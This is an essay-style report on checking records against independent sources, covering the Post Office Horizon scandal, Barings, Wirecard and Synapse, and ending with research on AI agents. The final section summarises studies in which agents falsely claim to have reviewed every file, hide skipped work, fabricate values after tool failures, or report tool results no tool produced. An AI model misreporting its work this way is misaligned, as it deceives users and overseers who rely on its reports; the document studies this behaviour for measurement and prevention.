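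The rest of the inquiry's report will explain in detail who knew what and when. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, dated 8 July (Williams, 2026), the chair said that five further volumes were still "some months away" and that he would publish them together. He had sent warning letters to the people and organisations he intended to criticise in Volumes 2 and 3, because they have a right to respond first.

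The police are waiting for the inquiry's final report before recommending charges, according to *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, an article on the journalist's website Post Office Scandal. At the end of November 2026 they said they were focusing on 15 suspects, according to headlines on NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

### The presumption that a computer was working

In criminal cases in England and Wales, courts presume that a computer was operating correctly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes this as a common law presumption, meaning that it comes from judges' decisions. To rebut it, a defendant first has to find some evidence of a fault.

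Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that the computer had been operating properly (Green, 2023, *Computer says guilty*). Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the Law Commission's recommendation. Mayer Brown notes that Parliament had repealed the equivalent rule for civil cases in 1995, but that no presumption replaced it in those cases.

#### For and against the presumption

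The main argument for the presumption is practical. Criminal cases involve phone records, card payments, breath tests and other computer evidence, most of which is correct and undisputed. Harold Thimbleby, a computer scientist who opposes the presumption, acknowledges that it speeds up litigation and avoids technical examinations of computer systems. The Law Commission thought that most computer errors were either easy to detect or came from data entry mistakes.

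Horizon is strong evidence against that last point. At Dalmellington the subpostmaster entered the right pouch, but the system still created false receipts that the totals didn't reveal. Subpostmasters also lacked the expertise and records to find such a fault themselves. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls rebutting the presumption "unreasonably difficult". Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) argue in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* that it undermines the presumption of innocence, and they propose a three-tier alternative.

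It is harder to say how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its writer knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted it. The presumption may still have influenced what lawyers thought they needed to prove. Green suggests that the prosecutions might have gone differently under section 69. But the Post Office could have met that section's requirement with a statement from Fujitsu that Horizon was working, and Fujitsu's staff did give evidence supporting the system.

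Withholding information was at least as serious a problem. Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, went on trial for theft in October 2010, a month after Fujitsu discovered the receipts and payments mismatch. Nobody told her defence about the fault, and the court sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Greenberg reports the government's warning that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading the court. A useful reform would therefore also give defendants the list of known faults, the record of remote changes and the underlying transactions.

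#### The state of reform

The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. By March 2026 it had not changed the law, and Lord Beamish complained in the House of Lords that ministers had treated the subject as "too hard to deal with". Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Baroness Chakrabarti's proposal to abolish the presumption. Under her amendment, courts could still admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, but they would have to be reasonably satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable. This largely answers the practical argument, because routine evidence would need no extra proof. Another amendment, in UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* papers, would have restored section 69.

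Citing a letter from the minister, Lord Arbuthnot told the House that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, while Germany requires systems to pass formal tests. He added that criminal justice in those countries continued to function. Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment after discussions with the minister. The minister seemed to Arbuthnot determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases.

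New rules could make prosecutors disclose more about a system and give defendants time to challenge it, but they may not be able to remove the presumption itself. In June 2026 the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. If the same limit applies to computer evidence, abolishing the presumption will need an act of Parliament or a decision by the courts. Any new rules will also have to address Baroness Kidron's question in the March debate, recorded in Hansard, of how people can show that a computer made a mistake if they have no proper access to the system.

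## Barings, Wirecard and Synapse

The Post Office compared Horizon's figures with the cash in its branches, but it had already decided to believe Horizon's. At Barings, Wirecard and Synapse, either nobody finished the comparison or the second record didn't come from an independent source.

| | Record the firm relied on | Independent record | Who should have compared them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barings | Funding requests and trading reports from Singapore | The Singapore exchange's record of trades and cash collected | Settlement and treasury staff in London |
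| Wirecard | Ledger balances for money in trust accounts | Replies sent directly by the banks | Wirecard's finance staff, then its external auditor |
| Synapse | Synapse's ledger of customer balances | Cash at each partner bank | Synapse and the banks |

### Barings

Nick Leeson ran the Singapore futures business of Barings, a London merchant bank. A futures contract fixes a price today for a purchase or sale at a later date. The exchange demands a cash deposit, called margin, on each contract and asks for more when the contract loses value.

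According to *Collapse of Barings*, by Singapore's National Library Board, Leeson became general manager in June 1993 and took charge of both the front office, which traded, and the back office, which processed the paperwork. He hid unauthorised trades and their losses in account 88888. A back office would normally expose such an account by matching the trader's records with the exchange's, but Leeson's back-office staff worked for him.

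Leeson could keep a loss out of the reports, but he still had to pay the exchange, and the money came from London. Barings advanced £760 million in total, according to The Independent. Officials at the exchange, Simex, told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that transfers of $921 million (about £580 million at the time) reached Singapore between the start of January and 24 February 1995. If both figures are right, roughly three quarters of the money left London in those last eight weeks.

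London therefore had its own record of every payment it made. Suppose Singapore asked for $30 million and said $20 million was for clients and $10 million for the bank's own trades. Staff in London could have looked for clients who owed the $20 million and for approved trades that needed the other $10 million. According to confidential documents that Barings drew up after the collapse and The Independent saw, nobody did a complete reconciliation of this kind.

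#### The warnings

Barings' internal auditors examined the Singapore office from 19 July to 1 August 1994. They warned senior managers in London that Leeson controlled both dealing and settlement, and called for him to immediately stop supervising the accounting. Newspapers date the warning to August or October, perhaps because the final report came out some time after the visit. Someone still had to trace the money to find out whether Leeson was already exploiting his control of both functions.

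High-level meetings from October onwards produced no action. The Independent reports that when Tony Hawes, the group treasurer, pointed out that the client loan accounts still needed reconciling, Barings gave the job to Simon Jones, its operations director for South Asia, and to Leeson himself. Barings also asked another executive to go to Singapore and supervise the back office, but he declined. Hawes went there on 6 February 1995, less than three weeks before the bank collapsed.

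Simex wrote to Jones to ask about account 88888 and a shortfall in its margin, according to The Independent's *Bank's report on Barings to slate senior managers*. The exchange also complained that nobody at the Singapore office seemed to know about the account when Leeson was away. *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report* describes how Michael Lim and Nicky Tan, who investigated for the Singapore government, found that a Barings company received daily details of margin calls on all the Singapore trades. Barings in London had much of the data it needed, but nobody used it to check Leeson's requests.

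#### The test and the loss

Barings could have asked Simex directly for a list of all its accounts there, with the positions and margin for each. Account 88888 would have been on the list, and staff in London could then have asked which client owned it.

However, some of the exchange's information came from Leeson. Simex required a daily report of large positions by client code, and he misled the exchange in those reports. The exchange directly observed the trades and the cash it collected, but it relied on Leeson for the client codes.

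Administrators took over Barings on 26 February 1995, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank* puts the loss at £827 million the next day and £927 million after all positions were closed.

The official British inquiry published its findings that July in the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). Lord Eatwell summarised its conclusions in a Lords debate (Hansard, 1995), listing Leeson's concealed trading first and "a total management failure at Barings" second. An official report quoted in The Independent concludes that the bank could probably have averted the collapse until February 1995, because the losses at the end of January were only a quarter of the final £827 million. That was still a very large loss, about £207 million, but Barings might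 have survived it. A reconciliation in January would probably have been early enough, and one in August, when the auditors gave their warning, would have left a far smaller loss.

### Wirecard

At Barings, Nick Leeson had to keep asking London for cash, which left a trail in the bank's own accounts. Wirecard's books instead showed large sums coming in, but a third party supposedly held the money.

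Wirecard processed card payments and belonged to the DAX, Germany's main share index. It referred some customers to partner companies, which processed their payments and owed Wirecard the fees less a commission. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that three such partners accounted for just over half of Wirecard's 2016 revenue and 95 percent of its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. It questioned whether many of the customers were real. Wirecard's supervisory board then hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate.

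KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) found that, according to Wirecard's books, the partners had paid about €1 billion into escrow accounts between 2016 and 2018. Third parties were supposed to hold this money as security because Wirecard had promised to cover the partners' losses. KPMG could check only €85 million of it against bank statements, and those statements came from Wirecard Bank, a subsidiary of the company under investigation.

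#### Who confirmed the money

For 2016 to 2018, the evidence for the escrow balances was a set of confirmations from the trustee who managed the accounts. KPMG received no statements or confirmations from the bank that was supposed to hold the money. The trustee had ended the relationship with Wirecard in late 2019 and, according to the company, no longer answered its inquiries.

The trustee's confirmations were not independent, because they came from the person whose custody of the money needed checking. Wirecard had also chosen the trustee, and KPMG saw no evidence that anyone had assessed the trustee's reliability or possible conflicts of interest.

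The revenue records had the same fault. Staff at Wirecard's subsidiaries compared the partners' statements with transaction figures from the partners' own platforms. They tolerated differences of up to 5 percent and documented the comparison with screenshots. Both records came from the partners, so a partner could have invented transactions and made the two records match.

Some of the paperwork should also have worried anyone checking it. Wirecard initially told KPMG that there were no formal minutes of its quarterly meetings with the partners in 2016 and 2017. On 23 April 2020, Wirecard's external auditor, EY, gave KPMG minutes for both years. KPMG dated its report four days later and did not test the authenticity of documents that arrived so late.

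#### What direct contact revealed

By December 2019 a different trustee was supposedly managing the money. KPMG saw confirmations from two banks, dated 16 and 17 March 2020 and addressed to EY, naming Wirecard companies as the beneficiaries. These looked like much better evidence, but KPMG wanted replies directly from the banks' neutral offices for handling such inquiries. The pandemic had delayed those replies, so KPMG would not vouch for the documents.

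KPMG also received more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019. Its unfinished analysis had found no material difference between the records and the accounts. But the records came from a Wirecard platform, so they couldn't show whether any money was in a bank in Asia.

KPMG concluded that it could not determine whether the partner revenues for 2016 to 2018 existed. But Wirecard claimed in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) that the revenues "have been verified" by the standard of an ordinary annual audit, and cited balance confirmations from partners and trustees. This reasoning treats a confirmation as good evidence regardless of who signs it.

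In June 2020 two banks in the Philippines told EY that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not a customer. The Philippine central bank said the money had never entered the country's financial system. On 22 June Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing, according to ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator. Wirecard filed for insolvency three days later, owing creditors about €3.5 billion. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 for breaches of duty in the Wirecard audits and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies.

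The auditor would have discovered that the money was missing if it had asked each bank directly, using an address that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had supplied. It could also have asked the trustee to transfer a large sum to an unrelated bank. A successful transfer would have been weaker evidence than a bank's reply, because a dishonest company could borrow the money for a few days.

### Synapse

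At Synapse, the banks and the cash were real, but nobody could reliably determine whose money it was. The company connected savings apps such as Yotta and Juno with banks. A bank generally pooled many customers' money in one "for the benefit of" (FBO) account, rather than opening an account in each customer's name. Synapse's ledger recorded how much each customer owned and which bank held it.

Synapse filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024. A month later the court ordered the appointment of a trustee, and Jelena McWilliams, a former head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), took the role. She first estimated that customers had balances of $265 million while the banks held only $180 million, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Synapse bankruptcy trustee says $85 million of customer savings is missing*. In *Chapter 11 Trustee’s Fourteenth Status Report*, McWilliams (2025) estimated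 the shortfall at $65 million to $95 million. She thought it predated the bankruptcy but couldn't establish its source.

By then the banks had returned more than $192 million, or 87 percent of the $219 million they reported holding in May 2024. The $219 million does not include the shortfall, so customers had received only about 61 to 68 percent of what the ledger showed they were owed.

The losses were very uneven. In The Reynolds Center's *The human cost of Synapse’s collapse* (2025), a 24-year-old Yotta customer says that Evolve, one of the banks, told him it had only $0.69 of the roughly $30,100 he had deposited. Many customers had believed that federal insurance protected them, but it covers bank failures, and none of the banks had failed.

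#### Why the banks could not settle it quickly

Each partner bank knew how much cash it held, but not necessarily who owned it. AMG National Trust, which held about $110 million, said in a statement attached to McWilliams's report that its customer was Synapse's brokerage subsidiary, not the people using the apps. When Synapse moved money between banks in bulk, it didn't tell AMG which users the money belonged to. So AMG couldn't trace a user's deposit, even with complete records of its own.

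The banks had good reason to distrust Synapse's ledger. *Chapter 11 Trustee's Sixth Status Report* (McWilliams, 2024) includes a statement from Lineage Bank that its cash matched the Federal Reserve's records but differed materially from the balance Synapse assigned to it. Evolve reported that customers' balances changed significantly from day to day when no money had moved. Both banks had an interest in blaming Synapse. Lineage's claim is stronger because the Federal Reserve keeps its own record of money moving between banks, but that record can confirm only the total at Lineage, not how much each customer owned.

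The data was also hard to get. Synapse owed its database and cloud suppliers an estimated $1.1 million, and by the end of July 2024 McWilliams had collected only $76,857 in cash for the estate. Lineage hired a former Synapse engineer and helped generate nearly 40 million monthly customer statements for April and May. The banks then had to trace transactions through one another, payment processors and a separate network of deposit accounts. Some of the app companies were slow to confirm balances or supply payment details.

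The bankruptcy court had limited power to speed things up. Banking Dive reports that Judge Martin Barash wasn't sure what he could do, because the money belonged to the customers and not to Synapse's estate.

To narrow the search, AMG suggested that the banks start from the last date when Evolve's cash agreed with Synapse's ledger and combine their summaries of cash movements from then on. AMG thought the main problem was too little money at Evolve, so its proposal wasn't neutral, but the method would be useful whoever was at fault. If the records agree on Monday and disagree on Tuesday, the checker needs to examine only one day's transactions. Without regular reconciliations, the checker may have to go back years.

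The shortfall was in the pooled accounts. A separate group of ordinary deposit accounts held a few million dollars, and McWilliams knew of no reported shortfall in them. That doesn't prove that pooling caused the losses, since the ordinary accounts held much less money and their transactions were probably simpler.

#### A daily comparison would have needed all the banks

Each evening, Synapse and its banks could have compared two figures for every bank:

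customer balances that the ledger assigned to the bank = cash in the bank's pooled account ± payments in transit

All the banks would have needed to check their records as of the same cut-off time. Suppose an intermediary's ledger assigns $60 million of customer balances to bank A, which holds $50 million, and $40 million to bank B, which holds $40 million. Bank A should find a gap of $10 million. But if the intermediary moves $10 million of balances to bank B in the ledger just before bank A checks, and moves them back before bank B checks, both banks will find a match. Comparing both at once would still show $100 million of balances against $90 million of cash.

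Even if the totals matched, individual customers' balances could have been wrong. The app companies had their own transaction histories, and comparing a sample of these with Synapse's ledger would have tested those balances.

AMG paid out nearly all the customer money it held according to Synapse's final ledger, which Lineage and Evolve considered unreliable. So a customer listed under AMG in that ledger could receive their full balance, while a customer of the same app listed under Evolve might receive almost nothing.

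#### The outcome so far

McWilliams later asked the court to dismiss the case or convert it to a liquidation. PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal* reports that she lacked the resources to investigate the exact size and cause of the shortfall.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sued Synapse in August 2025. It alleged that the company had not kept adequate records of where customers' money was or made sure that they matched the banks' records, according to the CFPB's *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc*. The court entered an agreed judgment on 12 September 2025. A token penalty allowed the bureau to compensate customers from a fund financed by other companies' fines, and the bureau allocated $46 million, according to EMARKETER's *Synapse meltdown comes closer to resolution with CFPB payout*. If all of that reaches customers, it would cover about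 half to 70 percent of the estimated shortfall.

Regulators have since acted against some of Synapse's partners. California fined Yotta $1 million over false claims about deposit insurance (Keely, *Fintech Yotta To Pay Calif. $1M Over False FDIC Claims*, 2026). Lineage Bank agreed to a consent order with the FDIC, PYMNTS reported on 31 July (*Former Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Agrees to FDIC Consent Order*, 2026). None of these actions has established where the missing money went.

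### Rules that require the comparison

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) already requires British investment firms that hold clients' money to reconcile it in two ways. The internal reconciliation compares what a firm owes its clients with the client money that its own books show in the bank. Both figures come from the firm, so this check can reveal that the firm has set aside too little, but not that the money is missing from the bank. The external reconciliation compares the firm's records with the bank's.

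If the firm can't immediately resolve a difference revealed by the external comparison, the rules also require it to assume that any record showing a shortfall in client money is right. The firm must cover that shortfall with its own money until it finds the cause. The Post Office instead made subpostmasters pay while the cause was still unknown.

Since 7 May 2026 the FCA has applied similar but stricter rules to payment firms and issuers of electronic money. These firms must make both comparisons on every reconciliation day, which excludes weekends and bank holidays. The FCA had found that payment firms that became insolvent between early 2018 and mid-2023 were missing an average of 65 percent of their customers' money.

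In September 2024, a few months after Synapse failed, the FDIC proposed a rule for American banks that hold pooled accounts from which customers can make payments. A bank would have to know each customer's share and compare those shares with its cash daily. It could let another company keep the customer records only if it had direct, continuous and unrestricted access to them, even if that company went bankrupt. Someone independent would have to check the outside company's records periodically. Each year, a bank executive would have to certify that the bank complied.

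| | Records to compare | Minimum frequency | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK investment firms | Amount owed to clients and the firm's own record of client money | Each business day | In force |
| UK investment firms | Firm's records and the bank's | As often as necessary, at most a month apart | In force |
| UK payment and e-money firms | Amount owed to customers and the firm's own record of protected money; firm's records and the bank's | Both on each reconciliation day | In force since 7 May 2026 |
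| US banks with pooled payment accounts | Each customer's share and the cash in the account | Daily | Proposed in September 2024; not final by mid-2025 |

#### Objections on cost

Payment firms told the FCA that daily reconciliation and annual audits would be disproportionately expensive for small businesses. The FCA dropped its plan to require reconciliations at weekends and on bank holidays. It also exempted firms from the new audit if they hold no more than £100,000 of customers' money over at least 53 weeks, and gave all firms nine months to prepare instead of six. These concessions were reasonable. A firm gains little from comparing its ledger with a bank statement on a Sunday if no payments have settled since Friday. But a small firm that skips the comparison for a month can lose track of a large share of its customers' money.

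In the United States, banking groups objected that the FDIC's definition would cover many accounts unrelated to savings apps, and they worried about the cost of building systems to exchange customer records every day. The first objection is sound, because some pooled accounts change rarely and already have reliable records. The objection to daily comparison is weaker for a business like Synapse's, whose ledger changed constantly. By the end of July 2024, McWilliams estimated that her advisers' fees had already reached about $1.3 million, and the banks were also paying for their own investigations. The banks and app companies would pay for daily reconciliation, but customers bore most of the cost of not having it, so a firm that considers only its own expenses will probably reconcile too rarely.

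## How AI agents' reports differ from what the agents did

Synapse's ledger described money that other companies held, so only those companies' records could show whether the ledger was right. AI agents also tell their users in ordinary sentences what they have done, which adds another description to the one in the log.

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web search, a command line or a supplier's ordering system. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the software that runs the agent, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result. This repeats until the model writes a final message to the user. The harness usually keeps a log of every request and result.

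### The report, the log and the outside world

Suppose a warehouse manager asks an agent to order 40 boxes of tape. The agent report is what the agent tells the manager, such as "I've ordered the tape." The log shows the request sent to the ordering tool and the tool's reply. The state of the outside world includes whether the supplier has an order for 40 boxes. *RECEIPT* (2026), a study of the commands that coding agents run, draws the same distinction between what an agent reports, what the harness records and what the process does.

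Any two of these layers can disagree, and each disagreement points to a different fault.

| Layers compared | Example of a mismatch | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Report and log | The agent says it ordered the tape, but the log contains no order | The agent described its actions wrongly |
| Log and outside world | The log shows a successful order, but the supplier has none | The tool's reply or the log was wrong |
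| Report and outside world | The agent says it ordered the tape, but the supplier has no order | Either of the above |

The manager cares most about the last comparison, but it doesn't show whether to fix the agent or the ordering tool. The agent may have invented the order, or it may have passed on a false success message from the tool.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' reports with what the agents did, using tests that include AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps. The apps' databases show whether an agent did what it claimed. Among agent designs that explicitly signal when they have finished, 75.8 percent of failures on AppWorld came with a false claim of success. This is a share of failures, not of all tasks, so an agent that rarely fails could have the same percentage.

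### OverclaimBench: reports against the log

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' reports with their logs. Its test suite, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent reviews between 100 and 519 files and writes a one-page brief. Three tasks involve code: a security audit, a review of an infrastructure configuration, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release. The other two are checking a collection of mathematical proofs and planning a software team's work from its backlog. The prompts ask the agent to explain how it scoped the review and do not encourage it to cheat.

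The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. A program used the tool results in each log to work out which files the agent had touched. A file counted as touched if at least one line found in no other file reached the agent. This could happen when the agent opened the file, searched it or had a subagent (a second agent that handles part of the task) read it. Seeing only the file's name didn't count.

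These are the pooled results for all twelve models:

| Outcome | Runs | Share of all 1,140 runs | Share of the 774 incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | |
| Left files out and disclosed it | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Left files out and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Left files out and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

The paper's abstract leads with two percentages that have different denominators. Agents failed to touch every file in 67.9 percent of all runs, and their reports were misleading in 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs. The second figure combines the last two rows of the table. Across all 1,140 runs, 622 reports, or 54.6 percent, were misleading. The abstract's range for individual models, 59 to 96 percent, also covers only incomplete runs.

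An agent's report can mislead by making a false claim or by leaving something out, and a false claim is more serious. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one proof out of 240 in one run and reported that it had read them all in full. In another run, GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but didn't mention that it had left 85 of them unopened. An agent can sensibly review a project by searching for risky code instead of reading every file, so whether the second report misleads depends on what the reader assumes. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs but failed to mention the gap in another 54, so it looks much better if only explicit false claims are counted.

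#### A lenient measure of reading

The measure is lenient because it counts a file as touched if the agent read even one line of it. In one proof review, GPT-5.6-sol received text from all 240 proofs but only 57 percent of the lines, then reported that it had read all 240. This run counted as complete. In 17.8 percent of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. A stricter definition would find more incomplete reviews and probably more false claims.

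#### A model as judge

Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged what each incomplete report claimed. It was given the agent's final message, any saved report that the message didn't reproduce, and a list of the files the agent had and hadn't touched, but not the log itself.

In OverclaimBench, the list of files made the judge's task much easier because the judge didn't have to infer how much the agent had read. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that model judges tend to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success, even though false reports also contain such messages.

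Smyth and colleagues had the judge assess each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1 percent of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report claimed full coverage or merely failed to mention the gap, so the combined figure of 80.4 percent is more stable than the split between the two. But repeating the test measures only the judge's consistency, because a judge that always read vague sentences too harshly would also give consistent verdicts.

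#### Missed defects

Each task contained one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm whose response someone had switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the defects, while agents that touched every file missed 32.4 percent. The abstract's "about 1.8 times" is the ratio of these two rates.

Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed 76.8 percent of the defects, even more than agents that falsely claimed a complete one, partly because many of these runs came from the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot. Agents missed defects mainly because they hadn't read the relevant lines, not because they made the false claim. They reported 83.2 percent of the defects for which they had read all the evidence and only 1.8 percent of the others. The false claim is harmful later, because a user who believes it has no reason to check the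 remaining files.

#### Subagents, and how far the rates apply

In a separate experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. With subagents, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. The misleading share of incomplete reviews rose from 80.7 to 93.8 percent, and the researchers conclude that delegation doesn't improve honesty. A user would still receive fewer misleading reports with subagents, about 183 instead of 276, because the agents finished more of the reviews.

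The researchers developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and they made them large because smaller ones didn't reliably produce false claims. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews, and an agent that summarises three documents may behave differently.

It is also unclear why agents overclaim. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward a convincing summary as much as finished work, but they didn't test this. OpenAI blamed similar false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by rewarding models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The three GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4 percent of their incomplete runs.

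Admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, checked the coding agents' final reports against records of their work. All nine reports that lacked support claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an auditor with little time should start with reports that claim completion.

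### Real sessions and developers' complaints

OverclaimBench used tasks designed by researchers. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 20,574 real sessions between software developers and coding agents, from 1,639 code repositories. The developers had either published the session logs themselves or agreed to public logging.

The study defines misalignment as a breakdown that became visible because the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. GPT-5.4 read the sessions and proposed 29,896 such episodes. A second pass removed those that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93 percent to be genuine.

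Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58 percent of the 16,118 episodes, or about 3,640. Typically, the agent said that a feature, test or upload had worked, and the developer's next message showed that it hadn't. The share of sessions with inaccurate self-reporting is lower, since one session can contain several episodes and another none. Even if all 3,640 episodes came from different sessions, they would cover only about 18 percent of all sessions.

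That 18 percent isn't an upper limit on false reports, because the sample includes only those that a developer noticed and complained about in the chat. It leaves out any that the developer believed, such as a false claim to have run a test, so the most convincing false reports are the least likely to be included. It also leaves out cases where the developer noticed the false report but fixed the code without complaining.

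The comparison is also less exact than in OverclaimBench, because Tang and colleagues compare the agent's report with what the developer wrote about the result, and the developer may have looked at the program, an error message or only part of the output. The study gives good evidence that false reports cause trouble in ordinary work, but poor evidence of how often they occur. Its sample also underrepresents private projects and companies' internal work.

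Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. The overall rate of episodes per developer message fell over the same period, so false reports did not necessarily become more common. The increase in share was also not statistically significant when the researchers looked separately at agents in code editors and agents on the command line.

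### Reports after a tool has failed

In OverclaimBench, agents could have read the files but didn't. An agent can also make a proper request and get nothing useful back. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* by comparing the agent's answer with the tool result it received.

Researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for exact values that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. The test harness forced the model to call the tool, which always returned an unusable result. The main analysis covers 688 questions. The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value that the tool's result didn't support, or if it declined to answer and invented a reason, such as a privacy policy.

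With a typical business prompt, 14.1 percent of the model's responses were dishonest, but the rate depended almost entirely on how the tool failed. When the tool returned an error status, no responses were dishonest. When it returned the status "ok" with an unusable value, the rate ranged from 3.5 percent when the tool's reply was cut off to 45.3 percent when the reply had "[REDACTED]" in place of the value. The true rate when the tool returns an error status is probably above zero, since under a plainer prompt the model gave one dishonest response in 86 to each kind of error.

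"Dishonest" includes some fairly harmless answers here. If the tool returns "#Zx!!" and the model reports that as the balance, the answer counts as fabrication, just as an invented balance of $4,182.30 does. Most users would notice that "#Zx!!" is nonsense, but the invented balance could end up in a spreadsheet.

A short instruction added to the prompt reduced the rate from 14.1 to 0.87 percent. The instruction told the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" on a separate line before answering, depending on whether the tool had returned a usable value. It improved 92 responses and made one worse. The instruction seems well worth adding, but every tool in the test failed, so the result doesn't show how often a model would write "FAILED" when the tool had worked. The tools were also simple simulations, and another Gemini model judged the answers. Sethi and colleagues suggest that developers could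 also make tools return a clear error whenever the value is unusable, so the model wouldn't have to guess.

#### Results without a tool call

Agents sometimes report a tool's result when no tool has run. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found this in 0 to 42.5 percent of runs, depending on the model. The rule used to identify these cases missed about a third of those a model judge flagged, so the true rates are probably higher.

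The harness was partly responsible. In 462 of the 469 commercial-model runs in which no tool ran, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same message. The harness accepted the answer and ended the run before carrying out the request. The user then received an invented temperature or appointment, even though the message included a request for the real one. Most of the models were older, and one, Qwen2.5-14B, used tools far more often through a different interface. These rates therefore describe particular combinations of model and harness.

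Comparing an agent's report with the log easily catches results the agent reported without making the request. A report of the weather in London, for example, should have a matching weather request in the log. Checking only whether the answer sounds right misses this fault. On the same 306 runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4 percent on a simple comparison with the words of a reference text, but 5.6 percent on a check of the executed calls and returned values.

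### Tools that report success without acting

In the studies of overclaiming and missing tool calls, the log showed that the agent's report was false. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) instead compared the tool's reply with the state that the tool was supposed to change. They examined tools in four benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models.

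MedAgentBench tests AI agents on a simulated medical records system. When an agent asks to add something to a patient's record, the test harness checks that the request has a valid format and replies that it was "accepted and executed successfully", but doesn't change the record. The MedAgentBench paper describes this deliberate simplification, but the agent isn't told about it.

An agent that orders a blood test in this system will see the success message and tell the user that it placed the order. The harness will log the same message. The agent's report matches the log, but the log records an event that never happened, which is a failure of occurrence.

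The benchmark's grading program has the same weakness. It looks for the success message and checks the content of the request, but never checks the patient's record for the entry. The benchmark's published success rates for such actions, up to 71.33 percent, therefore measure whether agents wrote correct requests. These rates may still be useful for comparing models, but they aren't evidence that any model updated a record.

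Other tools carry out only part of the requested action. In AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents' resistance to attack, the tool that books a rental car leaves the end time out of the stored booking but includes it in the success message, so anyone who reads the log will think the booking is complete. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that at least 5 of AgentDojo's 25 tools for changing data don't do everything in their descriptions. The true number may be higher, because their checking program missed most of the faults they planted to test it. The figure applies only to AgentDojo, and developers of real booking systems have stronger reasons to store the end time.

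#### The same fault outside benchmarks

Real tools can also indicate success when they have failed. By convention, an exit status of 0 means that a command succeeded, but *RECEIPT* describes commands that exit with status 0 without doing what the agent asked. For example, a program may ask for confirmation, receive no reply because the harness has closed its input, and skip the action. The log will look the same as if the program had done the work.

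*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that controlled a laboratory machine for coating mirrors with thin layers of material. The control software accepted one form of a command and then discarded it without logging anything, so a power supply stayed off while the caller treated it as on.

Even when the software handled a command properly, it replied as soon as it accepted the request, without waiting for the machine to act. The reply to an abort command came long before the machine was safe, because the shutdown took about 30 seconds. The paper therefore recommends sending a second request after each command to read the device's state.

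#### What agreement with the log can establish

Suppose an agent orders 40 boxes of tape and the ordering tool returns a confirmation, but the supplier's system rejected the order. The agent's report and the log both show that the order was placed, so reading every line of the log would not reveal the mistake. Even if the harness wrote the log without error, the match shows only that the agent described its log accurately. The manager would find the mistake by asking the supplier, or a week later when no tape arrives.

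How closely a log reflects what happened depends on the action. OverclaimBench checks whether text from a file reached the agent, which happens inside the harness, so the log is close to the event. A payment or an order takes effect outside the harness, and the log contains only what the tool returned.

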